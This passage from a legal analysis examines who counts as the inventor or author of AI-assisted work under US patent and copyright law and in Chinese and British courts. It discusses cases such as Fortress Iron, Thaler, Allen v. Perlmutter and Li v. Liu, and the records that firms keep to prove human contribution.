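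Adalimumab works by blocking TNF, so researchers who had settled on TNF might have thought of the drug before they saw the ranking. In that case the AI would have confirmed a human idea, as the government laboratory did with AZT. If they first thought of adalimumab when they read the list, the AI supplied half of the invention, the match between this drug and this disease. The published result would look the same either way, and only dated notes or testimony could show which happened.

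The case for a human inventor of DN1 looks weaker. Aarti Krishnan and colleagues used generative models to design antibiotics without giving them chemical fragments to start from. Chemists made and tested the 22 selected compounds, and DN1 proved potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections. A patent on DN1 would claim its structure, which no person knew until the system generated it. Setting criteria for a good antibiotic is close to posing a problem, as in *Smernoff*. The researchers' best argument would concern the selection. Someone who picked out DN1 understanding why it should work would resemble the researcher in *Bergendahl*, but the published account doesn't make clear how much people took part in choosing the 22 compounds.

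Rentosertib falls somewhere in between. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a new target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an enzyme called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. People told the system which regions of TNIK to aim for, then made and tested the molecules it proposed. If they used the results to redirect the design, they may have contributed to the molecule's structure as well as the goal. A human colleague who proposed the same structures would have had a strong claim to be a joint inventor.

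The comparison with laboratory equipment suits a system that checks whether a chemist's molecule binds to a target. It fits Tencent's ORI system poorly, because a microscope does not use one result to choose the next sample. ORI reportedly proposed sequences for an enzyme called chitinase and used repeated rounds of laboratory tests to improve them, until one remained active at about 85°C.

LM-5 is closest to DN1, since no person suggested any part of its structure.

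### An inventor nobody can add

Naming the wrong inventors doesn't always invalidate a patent. Section 256 of the Patent Act allows the patent office or a court to correct the list, even if the mistake was not innocent. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, decided on April 2, 2026, the Federal Circuit considered a case where correction was impossible.

Fortress sells outdoor railings. Its owner and an employee developed ready-made panels of vertical cables. Two employees of a Chinese company that handled quality control, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, suggested changes to the mechanism that tightens the cables, but Fortress's two patents named neither of them. After Fortress sued a competitor, Digger, in 2021, Lin and Huang's role came to light, and Fortress conceded that both were co-inventors. It found Lin and added him to the patents, but Huang had left his employer years earlier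 without a forwarding address.

Under section 256, a court can correct a patent only after giving notice and a hearing to all "parties concerned". Fortress argued that Huang was not one of them, since being named could only benefit him. The judges disagreed and held both patents invalid, according to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026). Under the statute, an error in naming inventors does not invalidate a patent if it "can be corrected", and the court inferred that an error that cannot be corrected does invalidate it. The Patent Act gives a patent to "whoever" invents something. The opinion states that "'Whoever' does not mean less than all", so the court also rejected the argument that one true inventor is enough.

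Fortress then looked for Huang again and found him. In its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed in May, it reported that it had asked the patent office to add him but that the office had not yet done so. It also argued that the ruling lets any co-inventor invalidate a patent by refusing to be named, even one who has already transferred all his rights. An engineer who moved to a competitor might have a reason to refuse.

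Several law firms have asked what *Fortress Iron* means for AI. Huang could be added as an inventor once somebody found him, but if an invention came entirely from a machine, there is no human inventor to find. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) imagines a lawsuit in which documents show that AI conceived an entire claimed invention. There would apparently be no permissible inventor to substitute and no way to save the patent. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* also draws a lesson from the ruling that goes well beyond missing humans.

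The danger is easy to overstate because lawyers can mean two different things by it. Some treat the AI as an omitted co-inventor, like Huang, which is hard to reconcile with *Thaler v. Vidal*. If an AI system cannot be an inventor, a patent that leaves it out has not omitted an inventor. The more serious possibility is that, because the AI supplied the essential part, none of the named people conceived the complete invention. The patent would then have no true inventor. An accused infringer could argue this without asking a court to treat a machine as a person.

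A patent with many claims may be at greater risk. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a news report in Chinese, summarises a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent. Suppose Larkmoor's chemists invented a better way to manufacture LM-5 and claimed it in the same patent as the molecule. If a court found that nobody at Larkmoor had conceived LM-5, the company might lose its rights in the manufacturing method too. The warning extends *Fortress Iron* to facts the court did not consider, but an applicant could reduce the risk by filing the method separately.

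### The argument that existing law copes

In response to these worries, the patent office argues that inventors have always relied on help. Its guidance quotes an older ruling that inventors may "use the services, ideas, and aid of others" without making them co-inventors. It also cites the Supreme Court's 1853 decision on Samuel Morse's telegraph, which held that it made no difference whether Morse learned from books or from conversation with scientists.

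On this view, a chatbot is one more source of advice. IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* (2025) gives the example of a chemist who asks ChatGPT to suggest new compounds. She uses her expertise to select one, refines it and conceives a practical use for it. She is the inventor, and OpenAI has no claim because it conceived no element of her invention. In *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, Akopyan (2026) accepts that some warnings about AI are real but thinks most misidentify what went wrong, and blames bad judgment and the use of the wrong channels.

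The argument is convincing for the chemist in that example, who does three things after the machine has answered, but less convincing if she does none of them. Morse gathered information and combined it into a telegraph. If somebody had handed him a working design and asked him to approve it, the ordinary rule would have made that person, not Morse, the inventor. To protect LM-5, a court would have to hold that the rule is different when the finished design comes from a machine. It could reason that because no other mind had conceived the design, the first person to understand it conceived it. *Bergendahl* offers some support for this, but the board that decided it was considering human researchers.

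The rules of evidence also help patent owners. A court presumes that a patent is valid, and a challenger must prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) points out that if a record is too thin to show who conceived an invention, a challenger can't use it to prove that the named inventor didn't. This protects owners who kept few records, but it would not help Larkmoor much if its logs showed exactly how the system arrived at LM-5.

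No American court appears to have ruled yet on a defence that an AI, not the named inventor, conceived a patented invention. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Are Shields Protecting Inventions From AI Misuse* describes the boundaries of AI inventorship as not yet fully litigated. As of mid-November 2026, according to 商傳媒, judges had not taken a position on the patent office's approach, and the guidance that examiners follow does not bind them. Years can pass between an invention and a lawsuit over it, so a patent application filed today may first be tested in court in the 2030s.

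### Penalties for a false account

American law requires patent applicants to be honest, although the patent office rarely checks whether they are. Each inventor must sign an oath or declaration that they believe they are an original inventor of what the application claims. A wilfully false statement is a crime punishable by a fine or up to five years in prison. Inventors, their lawyers and others substantively involved in an application also owe the office a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose whatever they know to be material to whether it should grant the patent.

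The duty to disclose does not require applicants to report every use of AI. Manatt advises litigators to argue that using AI was as immaterial as using any other software. The argument works if a human conceived the invention. If no human did, the AI's role would determine whether the office could grant a patent, and an applicant who knew this would have to disclose that role.

An applicant who deceives the office risks a finding of inequitable conduct, which makes the entire patent unenforceable. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the Federal Circuit made this hard to prove. The accused infringer must show that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the office, and that the office would not have granted the patent had it known the truth. The second requirement does not apply to egregious misconduct, such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit. A chemist who swore that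 she had invented a molecule she first saw in a finished report could come close to such misconduct.

IPWatchdog considers inequitable conduct a smaller risk than it appears, since poor records are not evidence of an intention to deceive. The test for conception is also so uncertain that many people could sincerely believe they had met it. But a patent that names the wrong inventors can be invalid even if everyone acted in good faith, so invalidity is probably the greater risk for a firm that understates its system's role without quite lying about it.

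### Keeping records of who thought of what

Since the dispute is likely to come years later, lawyers advise firms to gather evidence during the work. Rich and Borella suggest that inventors sketch or describe their idea before using an AI tool, record any changes they make to its designs, and keep their prompts and the tool's responses.

How much a prompt proves about human contribution may depend on how specific it is. According to Nixon Peabody, as reported by 商傳媒, giving an AI the genetic data of patients with a particular cancer and telling it to find genes that meet stated conditions could help to show that the AI was carrying out human instructions. Asking it to find every possible therapy in a mass of cancer data could not, and the company seeking the patent would need evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards. McGuireWoods' *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the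 Same* suggests that those challenging a patent look for prompts that ask the AI to solve the problem itself, such as one asking how to overcome the limits of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip.

IPWatchdog is more sceptical of prompt logs as evidence of conception. An instruction to "propose a mechanism that resists rotation during installation" describes a goal, even if the log records the exact time and the engineer's name. The AI's answer proves only that the system produced something and that a person dealt with it. This view seems closer to the case law, because even a detailed description of a problem is not a solution. A prompt is good evidence of conception only if it already contains the solution or a substantial part of it.

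The article recommends that the inventor write a dated statement describing the solution and stating plainly what the AI did and did not contribute. It warns that a claim of unaided conception is worse than no statement if other records contradict it. Most organisations keep only the final design, but the article also advises firms to keep a record of the options they rejected and why, because an engineer who can explain why one candidate works and the others don't shows that she understands the invention.

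Logs can help a challenger as well as an owner. In a copyright suit by *The New York Times* against OpenAI, a federal judge upheld an order to produce about 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed. Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* suggests that courts in patent cases may also compel firms to hand over their prompts. A firm that expected its logs to hurt its case might be tempted to keep fewer of them, and it would partly benefit from doing so because of the burden of proof.

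Firms can also respond by changing how they work. Larkmoor could have its system present the ten best molecules instead of one, and ask a chemist to choose one and record her reasons. If she studied the structures and used her own judgment, the company would have a better claim to the patent, and perhaps a better drug. But the file might look much the same if she always picked the top-ranked molecule and copied the system's explanation into her notes.

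## Who is the author of AI output in the United States?

In American copyright law, a machine cannot be an author, but a person who uses one can. No court has yet decided how much that person must contribute. The Copyright Office says that typing prompts (instructions to an AI system) is not enough, and the artist Jason Allen is challenging that view in federal court in Colorado.

### A picture without a human author

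Stephen Thaler brought the leading American cases on both machine inventors and machine authors. In May 2019 he applied to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture from a system he called the Creativity Machine. On the form, he listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the work as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human had created it.

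The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at what it assumes about authors. Authors own property, and the length of their copyright usually depends on when they die. Their widows and children can inherit some of their rights. Authors sign transfers, and they can intend to merge their work with someone else's. None of this makes sense for a machine. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people own and repair.

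The court reasoned that the provisions fit together only if authors are human, but it did not claim that every author must have all these attributes. In the nineteenth century, married women wrote copyrighted books although the law barred them from owning the copyrights. The court added that the Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act.

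Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors, because an employer counts as the author of what its employees write. The court answered that an employer is only "considered the author" under the Copyright Act. This rule transfers a human author's rights to the employer, and the Creativity Machine had no rights to transfer.

In the district court, Thaler made his most promising argument, that he was the author himself because he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", but he made it too late. He had twice told the Copyright Office that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship", and the district judge held that he had waived the new argument by not making it to the Office. Thaler disputed this in only one sentence of his appeal, so the D.C. Circuit did not consider the argument. As in his British patent case, the courts ruled against Thaler based on his own description of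 the facts, and no court investigated what he or the machine had done.

On March 2, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. This leaves the D.C. Circuit's decision in place without ruling on who was right. The decision binds only the federal courts in Washington, so a judge in Colorado can disagree with it. The Supreme Court also left open three questions that the D.C. Circuit had avoided: whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, whether a person in Thaler's position could claim to be the author, and how much AI an author can use.

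A firm would be wrong to tell investors that the Supreme Court had ruled out copyright in AI-assisted work. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the author only has to be a human, such as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". It said disputes over how much the AI had contributed were irrelevant to Thaler's case because he had claimed no human author.

### Why the Copyright Office gives prompts no credit

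The Copyright Office has tried to answer the question that the court avoided. It asked for public comments on AI in 2023 and received more than 10,000, about half of them on whether copyright should cover what AI produces. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make the user an author.

The reasoning starts from the rule that copyright does not cover ideas. Courts have applied this rule to people who hire others. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what her company's software should do and how it should sort data. She was not an author because she wrote none of the code. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man gave a printing firm a set of maps and directed in detail how to combine them. He could be the author because the printer only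 carried out his design. The court said that such work must be "rote or mechanical transcription".

If an AI system worked like the printer, its user would be the author. The Office thinks that current systems work more like the programmers. For example, it prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a string of photographic terms. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but lacked the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. It also showed an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. The system had determined the cat's breed, pose and expression. When the Office entered the same prompt again, the new picture showed a very different cat.

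In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, rewriting a prompt many times does not make the user an author, because copyright protects originality rather than hard work and each new prompt only "re-rolls" the dice. Choosing the best result is not authorship either. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared it to walking into a gallery with an elephant at sunset in mind and finding a painting that matches.

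Other commenters disagreed. Pamela Samuelson and two fellow law professors argued that someone whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her own original conception should be its author. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman makes a similar objection in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), where he criticises the Copyright Office for categorically denying that prompting could produce enough human authorship.

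The Office's position is less categorical, since it accepted that a future system might follow prompts closely enough to change the answer. But its conclusion depends on a factual claim about how well people can control AI systems in general, and one example, a picture of a cat, is weak support for that claim. The claim also dates from January 2025, and image generators have improved since. Better technology would not necessarily give users more control, though. The Office pointed out that some systems rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, which can improve the picture while reducing the user's control.

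### Contributions that count

A person can still own the copyright in part of a work that contains AI output. The US Copyright Office recognises three kinds of contribution: arranging AI material creatively, modifying it, and supplying human work that remains visible in the result.

Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* shows that an arrangement of AI-generated pictures can qualify for copyright protection. Kashtanova wrote the text and used Midjourney, an image generator, to make the pictures, entering what Kashtanova described as "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Copyright Office first registered the comic without knowing that Kashtanova had used Midjourney. After finding out, it decided in February 2023 to cancel the registration and issue a narrower one, which covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected the pictures and arranged them with the words on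 each page, but not the pictures themselves. Reprinting a page would probably infringe the copyright, but reusing one picture on a poster probably would not.

Kashtanova had more success with a single image, *Rose Enigma*. This time the artist drew a masked face with roses by hand, gave the drawing to an AI system and asked for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head. The result kept the mask's outline, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. The Office registered it in March 2023, but only for the human drawing "clearly perceptible" in the image. Kashtanova gave up any claim to what the AI had added, such as the realistic skin and the lighting.

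Supplying a human-made work to an AI system is not enough for registration if that work is obscured in the output. Another applicant gave an AI system a photograph and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. In December 2023, the Office's Review Board refused to register the result, *Suryast*, partly because the photograph was no longer clearly visible in it.

The rule on modifications is harder to apply. Midjourney lets users mark part of a picture and type a new prompt for that part alone. In one of its demonstrations, a user replaces a stretch of a meadow trail with a stream. The system still draws the stream from a prompt, but the user decides where it goes. The Office thinks such tools can give a user enough control over individual elements to claim copyright, depending on the case. An artist who makes ten such changes may therefore own some rights in the result,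 even if typing hundreds of prompts for the whole picture might have given them none.

The same rules would apply to Larkmoor's laboratory reports. If a chemist typed "write a report on LM-5" and the system wrote every sentence, Larkmoor would have no copyright in the text. If she pasted in four pages of her own notes and asked the system to tidy them, the company would own the copyright in whatever remained recognisably hers. A long text prompt can be hard to distinguish from a human draft, so her description of what she typed could affect whether copyright covers the report.

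### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art competition at a state fair. He applied to register it on September 21, 2022, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. The examiner learned from national press coverage that Allen had used Midjourney, and asked him how he had made the picture.

Allen replied that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four candidate images each time, so he may have seen about 2,500. He asked for variations on one he liked, accepted one of those, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He said his prompts had included terms for subject, tone, colour, composition and era, but he refused to reveal the prompts themselves because doing so, he said, could be like explaining a magic trick.

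The Copyright Office offered to consider registering Allen's own edits if he excluded the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused the application and then two requests for reconsideration. Allen sued, and in August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial. According to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*, the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him. The government replied on January 16, 2026, with its own request for judgment. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

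The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney made the expressive choices. The filing compares him to a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several versions before accepting one. It quotes warnings in Midjourney's user guide that "anything you leave out will be randomized" and that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. It also cites a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears, which produced four quite different bunnies, several with high ears and at least one that looked unhappy.

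The government has a strong argument that effort does not create copyright. Its account of what Allen's prompts did is more open to dispute. It argues that nothing shows the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. Even if that is true, the government overlooks that Allen may have learned from hundreds of attempts which words produced the light or costumes he wanted, so the last prompt might have controlled far more of the picture than the first. But he has made this hard to prove by keeping the prompts secret. The Office could not compare his instructions with the image, and he never told it that he had specified the number of people, the dresses or the placement of the lights.

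Even a clear win for the government might have little bearing on artists working today. In a footnote, its lawyers set aside image models released since early 2025, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. An artist can tell such a model to move a lamp and leave everything else alone. According to the government, Allen never had that kind of control and could only accept each image whole or try again.

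### The comparison with a camera

Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen also compares Midjourney to a camera. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court considered whether a photographer could be an author when a machine had formed the image. It held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and evoked the expression.

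Both sides agree that an author can use a machine. The government argues that Sarony chose the specific visual details himself, and that photographers own only what comes from such choices. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), a court held that a photographer's copyright in a picture of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

Allen responds that luck has never prevented copyright. He cites *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), where a court suggested that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting slip as his own. The government replies that the engraver would be adopting his own accident, whereas Allen wants to adopt choices Midjourney made. That distinction is sound, but it assumes that Midjourney's choices were not Allen's, which is the point in dispute.

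A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running in a forest is a better test. The photographer does not decide which animal walks past or when. The Office accepts that such a picture can have copyright, mainly because the photographer chose the angle, location, speed and exposure. It considers the degree of human control, not whether the result was predictable. Allen's choices of composition, colour and style resemble these settings, but a camera's angle fixes exactly what is in the frame, while the word "Renaissance" is compatible with countless pictures. This favours the government, at least for the version of Midjourney that Allen used.

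Allen could draw some support from a commission that the D.C. Circuit relied on in Thaler's case, which Congress had set up in the 1970s to study new technology. The commission concluded that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is an "inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. If that described Midjourney, its user would always be the author. The Office uses a different test, from 1965, under which it decides whether a person or a machine "conceived and executed" the expression, so a picture may have no author.

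The Colorado court may not settle these questions. It decides for itself what the Copyright Act means, but it must accept the Copyright Office's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The government argues that if Allen wins, the judge can only send his application back to the Office for reconsideration.

### One picture under four descriptions

Allen's picture would look the same whichever account of its making he gave, but the Office's response would not be.

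| Description on the application | What the Office would register |
|---|---|
| Allen is the author; AI is not mentioned | Probably the whole picture, if the examiner had not learned about Midjourney |
| Allen directed Midjourney with 624 prompts and claims everything | Nothing |
| Midjourney generated an image; Allen edited it and claims the edits | Probably the edits |
| A machine created the picture autonomously | Nothing |

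The first three descriptions follow Allen's dealings with the Office, and the last borrows Thaler's wording.

The wording of an application affects what Allen can enforce but not what he owns. Copyright needs no registration, but the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing. A registration certificate also creates a presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated in it are true. If Allen had received one for the whole picture, anyone he sued would have had to prove that Midjourney made most of it.

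The narrower registration, which covers only Allen's retouching, could still let him sue someone who copied the finished picture exactly, because the copy would include that retouching. It would give him much less protection against someone who repainted the scene without his edits.

An American patent applicant can name a chemist as the inventor and leave out the AI, as long as the chemist really conceived the invention. But a copyright applicant who is honest about using AI usually has to give up the claim to part of the work.

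### Disclosing AI and the cost of hiding it

Since March 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office has told applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to describe briefly what the human author contributed. It does not ask for a list of tools or the exact proportions. Using AI to brainstorm, find errors in code or remove a passer-by from a photograph does not normally affect copyright. The Office bases this requirement on section 409 of the Copyright Act, which lets it ask for information bearing on the existence or ownership of a copyright. It applies the same rule to other material that an applicant cannot claim, such as an old novel reprinted with a new introduction.

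Under section 411(b) of the Act, an owner can still rely on a certificate that contains inaccurate information, unless the applicant knew it was inaccurate and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. When someone alleges this in a lawsuit, the judge must ask the Office whether it would have refused registration.

The Supreme Court interpreted "knew" in applicants' favor in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric designer, had won a copyright case over a pattern against the clothing chain H&M. H&M argued that the registration was invalid because Unicolors had wrongly combined 31 designs in one application. The Court held that an applicant who misunderstands the law lacks the required knowledge, just like one who is mistaken about the facts. An artist who sincerely believes that her prompts made her the author might therefore keep her registration.

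But judges don't have to believe every claim of ignorance. The Court said they can consider how complex the rule was and how much experience the applicant had with copyright. A company whose lawyers had read the 2023 guidance would find it hard to claim an honest mistake. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), which the government cites against Allen, a court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude another person's work.

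A registration certificate can remain valid despite an honest mistake in the application, but material that no human made still has no copyright. An accused infringer can therefore still try to show that a machine made the part they copied.

The other penalties are mild. Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact in a copyright application is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $2,500 fine, whereas a false patent declaration can lead to prison. Kashtanova lost a registration and received a narrower one. A business may lose more in a lawsuit. Owners usually cannot obtain statutory damages, which are fixed by law and do not require proof of loss, unless they registered before the infringement began. A firm that had to replace an invalid registration during a dispute could lose them.

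Concealment is also hard to detect. The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. It noticed Allen because his picture had won a prize and newspapers were already discussing it as AI art. An unknown illustrator who named herself as the author of a similar picture would probably have received a certificate.

By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, up from hundreds a year earlier. If "thousands" means fewer than ten thousand, that is less than 1% of the roughly 1.4 million applications it would have examined since the 2023 guidance. The share seems low given how common AI tools became in that period, but it doesn't show how many applicants hid their use of AI, because many uses need no disclosure and some people never try to register AI output.

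As with patents, AI authorship is most likely to come to light in a lawsuit, and only if the accused infringer suspects it and has enough money at stake to investigate. Larkmoor could register software that its system had written, name the company as the author on the theory that employees wrote it, and never have to defend that statement unless it sued somebody for copying the code.

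## How do copyright rulings in other countries reward different claims?

The U.S. Copyright Office refused registration to both Jason Allen, who said he had directed Midjourney with 624 prompts, and Stephen Thaler, who said his machine had worked alone. Elsewhere, either claim can help. A Chinese court recognised a user as the author of a picture because of the prompts and settings the user chose. British law gives copyright to some works that have no human author, and Ukraine has a separate right for such works. In most of continental Europe, someone who only typed general prompts will probably fail with either claim.

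### Directing the system in China

On February 24, 2023, a Chinese internet user named Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photographic close-up of a young woman at dusk. Li downloaded models that other people had shared online and typed prompts for the style, the setting, the light, and the woman's skin, eyes and braids. Li also entered a much longer list of things to avoid, such as cartoons and missing fingers, and had copied nearly all of it from a forum.

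According to the Beijing Internet Court's ruling in *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li generated a first picture and then revised it in three steps. Li changed the weight of one model to 0.75, changed the random seed (a number from which the software starts) from 2692150200 to 2692150199, and added terms such as "shy" and "cool pose". Li posted the fourth picture online with the label "AI illustration". Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem, without the watermark that identified Li's account, and Li sued.

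The judges ruled that Li was the author, though they conceded that Stable Diffusion had drawn essentially all the lines and colours. They reasoned that Li had designed the figure through prompts, arranged the composition through settings, and shown personal taste in revising the result. Changing a prompt or setting in court produced a different picture, so they concluded that the process was not mechanical.

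Like the U.S. Copyright Office, the Beijing court compared prompting to commissioning a painting, but it reached the opposite result. It agreed that a commissioned painter is normally the author, because the painter has a will and adds their own judgment. Current AI models have no free will and are not legal persons, so the court concluded that the model, unlike the painter, could not be the author. It also ruled out the model's designers, who had made only the tool and claimed no rights to its output in their licence.

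This answer is incomplete because a picture may have no author, so the lack of a rival author does not prove that Li made the expressive choices. For example, changing the last digits of the seed altered the picture, but the number does not describe a face or a pose, so Li could only look at the result and decide whether to keep it. The prompts about light and composition are better evidence of authorship.

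Li won an apology and the legal minimum of 500 yuan, about $70. The court also held that good faith and the public's right to know required Li to label the picture clearly as AI-made, and it approved of the label Li had used. Li could therefore be open about using the software and still hold copyright in the whole picture, which American applicants usually cannot do.

### Chinese courts ask for records

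A court in Changshu became the second in China to protect an AI-generated image, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. A designer of children's chairs later lost a copyright case over three pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs that she had made with Midjourney. She had posted the pictures with her prompts, hoping to interest manufacturers. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) reports that after licensing talks with one group of companies failed, the companies used her prompts to generate similar designs, modified them over several rounds and sold the chairs.

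In China, a woman who had used Midjourney to design chairs sued for copyright infringement and asked for 200,000 yuan. The Zhangjiagang People's Court rejected her claim on March 19, 2025, and she lost her appeal. She had entered her prompts once and had not modified the results. When she tried almost the same prompts again, Midjourney produced noticeably different chairs, which the court took as a sign that she had not controlled the design. The court said a claimant needs clear records of distinctive choices and changes, such as refined prompts and adjusted settings.

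Technology's Legal Edge argues that the court applied the same principle as in the earlier cases to weaker facts. That seems right, but the claimant's choice of software may also have counted against her. Li could fix the seed in Stable Diffusion and reproduce each step for the judges. Someone who made equally careful choices in a program with less repeatable results would have more trouble proving them.

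In September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court refused to protect an image because the claimant had no original prompts or generation records. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* reports that the claimant had made the image while working with a technology company, which said both sides had helped write the prompts. The claimant tried to re-create the process during the lawsuit, but the court rejected these attempts because they were not consistent or comparable with the original. Li had also relied on a video reconstruction made later, but it ended with the disputed picture, and nobody offered evidence against it.

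The court still stood by its earlier ruling, and that same month put Li's case first in its list of model AI cases (北京互联网法院, *涉人工智能典型案例*, 2025). But a claimant now has to explain the idea behind the image, the commands they used, and how they selected and modified the results, with evidence for each. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, describe this as a stricter approach that later decisions have followed.

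An art company from Chengdu sued in Shanghai to protect its prompts instead of its pictures. Its six prompts combined Art Nouveau, a particular painter's style, deep-sea creatures and mirror symmetry. The defendants entered the same prompts into Midjourney and published very similar images. On November 6, 2025, the Huangpu District People's Court dismissed the claim in three steps, which the Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가*, sets out:

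- The prompts listed elements side by side, without a logical or layered structure.
- The elements were conventional in art, and nothing showed the company's own aesthetic judgment.
- The prompts described the mood and parts of a picture in the abstract, so they were ideas and not expression.

The court accepted that a prompt with a narrative structure, unusual language or highly creative editing could qualify for copyright. According to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*, Shanghai's high court has since included the case in its own list of typical disputes. The ruling doesn't contradict *Li v. Liu*, since it concerned the text of the prompts. A user might own a picture without owning the words that produced it, just as a photographer owns a photograph but not the camera settings.

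Copyright claims are stronger when humans do more of the writing. In a criminal case in Guangzhou, two people had recorded and resold more than 1,700 short dramas made with AI. They argued that the dramas were automated output that nobody owned. According to Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying*, the court disagreed because the creators had supplied original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts. It fined the defendants and gave them suspended sentences of eight months.

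All these decisions come from lower courts. China's Supreme People's Court issued its first general rules on AI disputes on September 7, 2026, and they do not settle whether AI output can have copyright. The court says in its announcement, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), that it left questions open where agreement was not yet possible. 刘 (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports that Li Jian, who heads one of the court's divisions, said opinions on the copyright question had differed widely during drafting. Another Chinese court could therefore still reject the reasoning in *Li v. Liu*.

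The new rules cover pictures that copy somebody else's work. A party cannot escape responsibility just by saying that AI generated the picture, and judges are to consider each party's role in generating it. A user who claims to have controlled every detail may gain a copyright, but would then find it harder to blame the software if the picture turned out to be a copy.

### Works without an author in Britain

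The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works, which section 178 defines as those a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work as its author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year the work was made, which is usually much shorter than ordinary copyright.

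A firm that says no human created its picture therefore meets the first condition for this kind of copyright. It still has to show who made the arrangements. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* says this will usually be the person who enters the prompts. The best-known English decision on the question is *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), which concerned the pictures that an arcade pool game displayed during play. The High Court held that the person who had devised the game and written its program made the arrangements, not the player. By analogy, the developer of an image generator might claim copyright in its output. The user has a better argument than the player did, though, because the user, unlike the player, sets out to make a picture.

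The other difficulty is that the Act protects a literary or artistic work only if it is original. British courts now read this as requiring the work to be its author's own intellectual creation, a test they took from EU law. The Court of Appeal applied it in *THJ Systems v. Sheridan* (2023), a case about the graphic display of trading software. If a picture has no human author, it is hard to see whose intellectual creation it could be. If a person made enough creative choices to pass the test, that person looks like an ordinary human author, and section 9(3) is unnecessary.

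Parliament presumably meant section 9(3) to protect something, so a court could avoid the contradiction by applying a different test to computer-generated works, perhaps asking only whether the picture was copied. But nobody can be sure that a court would do this, so a firm relying on the provision might learn during a lawsuit that it had no copyright.

The UK government would like to remove section 9(3). Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, followed a consultation that showed the provision was uncertain and little used, according to Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the government's preferred approach as ending protection for wholly computer-generated works. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) adds that the government has put off the decision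 while it monitors developments.

According to IPKat's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, works that people make with AI's help could keep their copyright if the UK repeals its protection for works with no human author. A British firm would then have the same reason as an American one to emphasise the human contribution. Until Parliament acts, the firm can argue that its designer created a picture or, as a fallback, that the picture has no human author and the firm holds the copyright because it made the arrangements for producing it.

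### India and Ukraine

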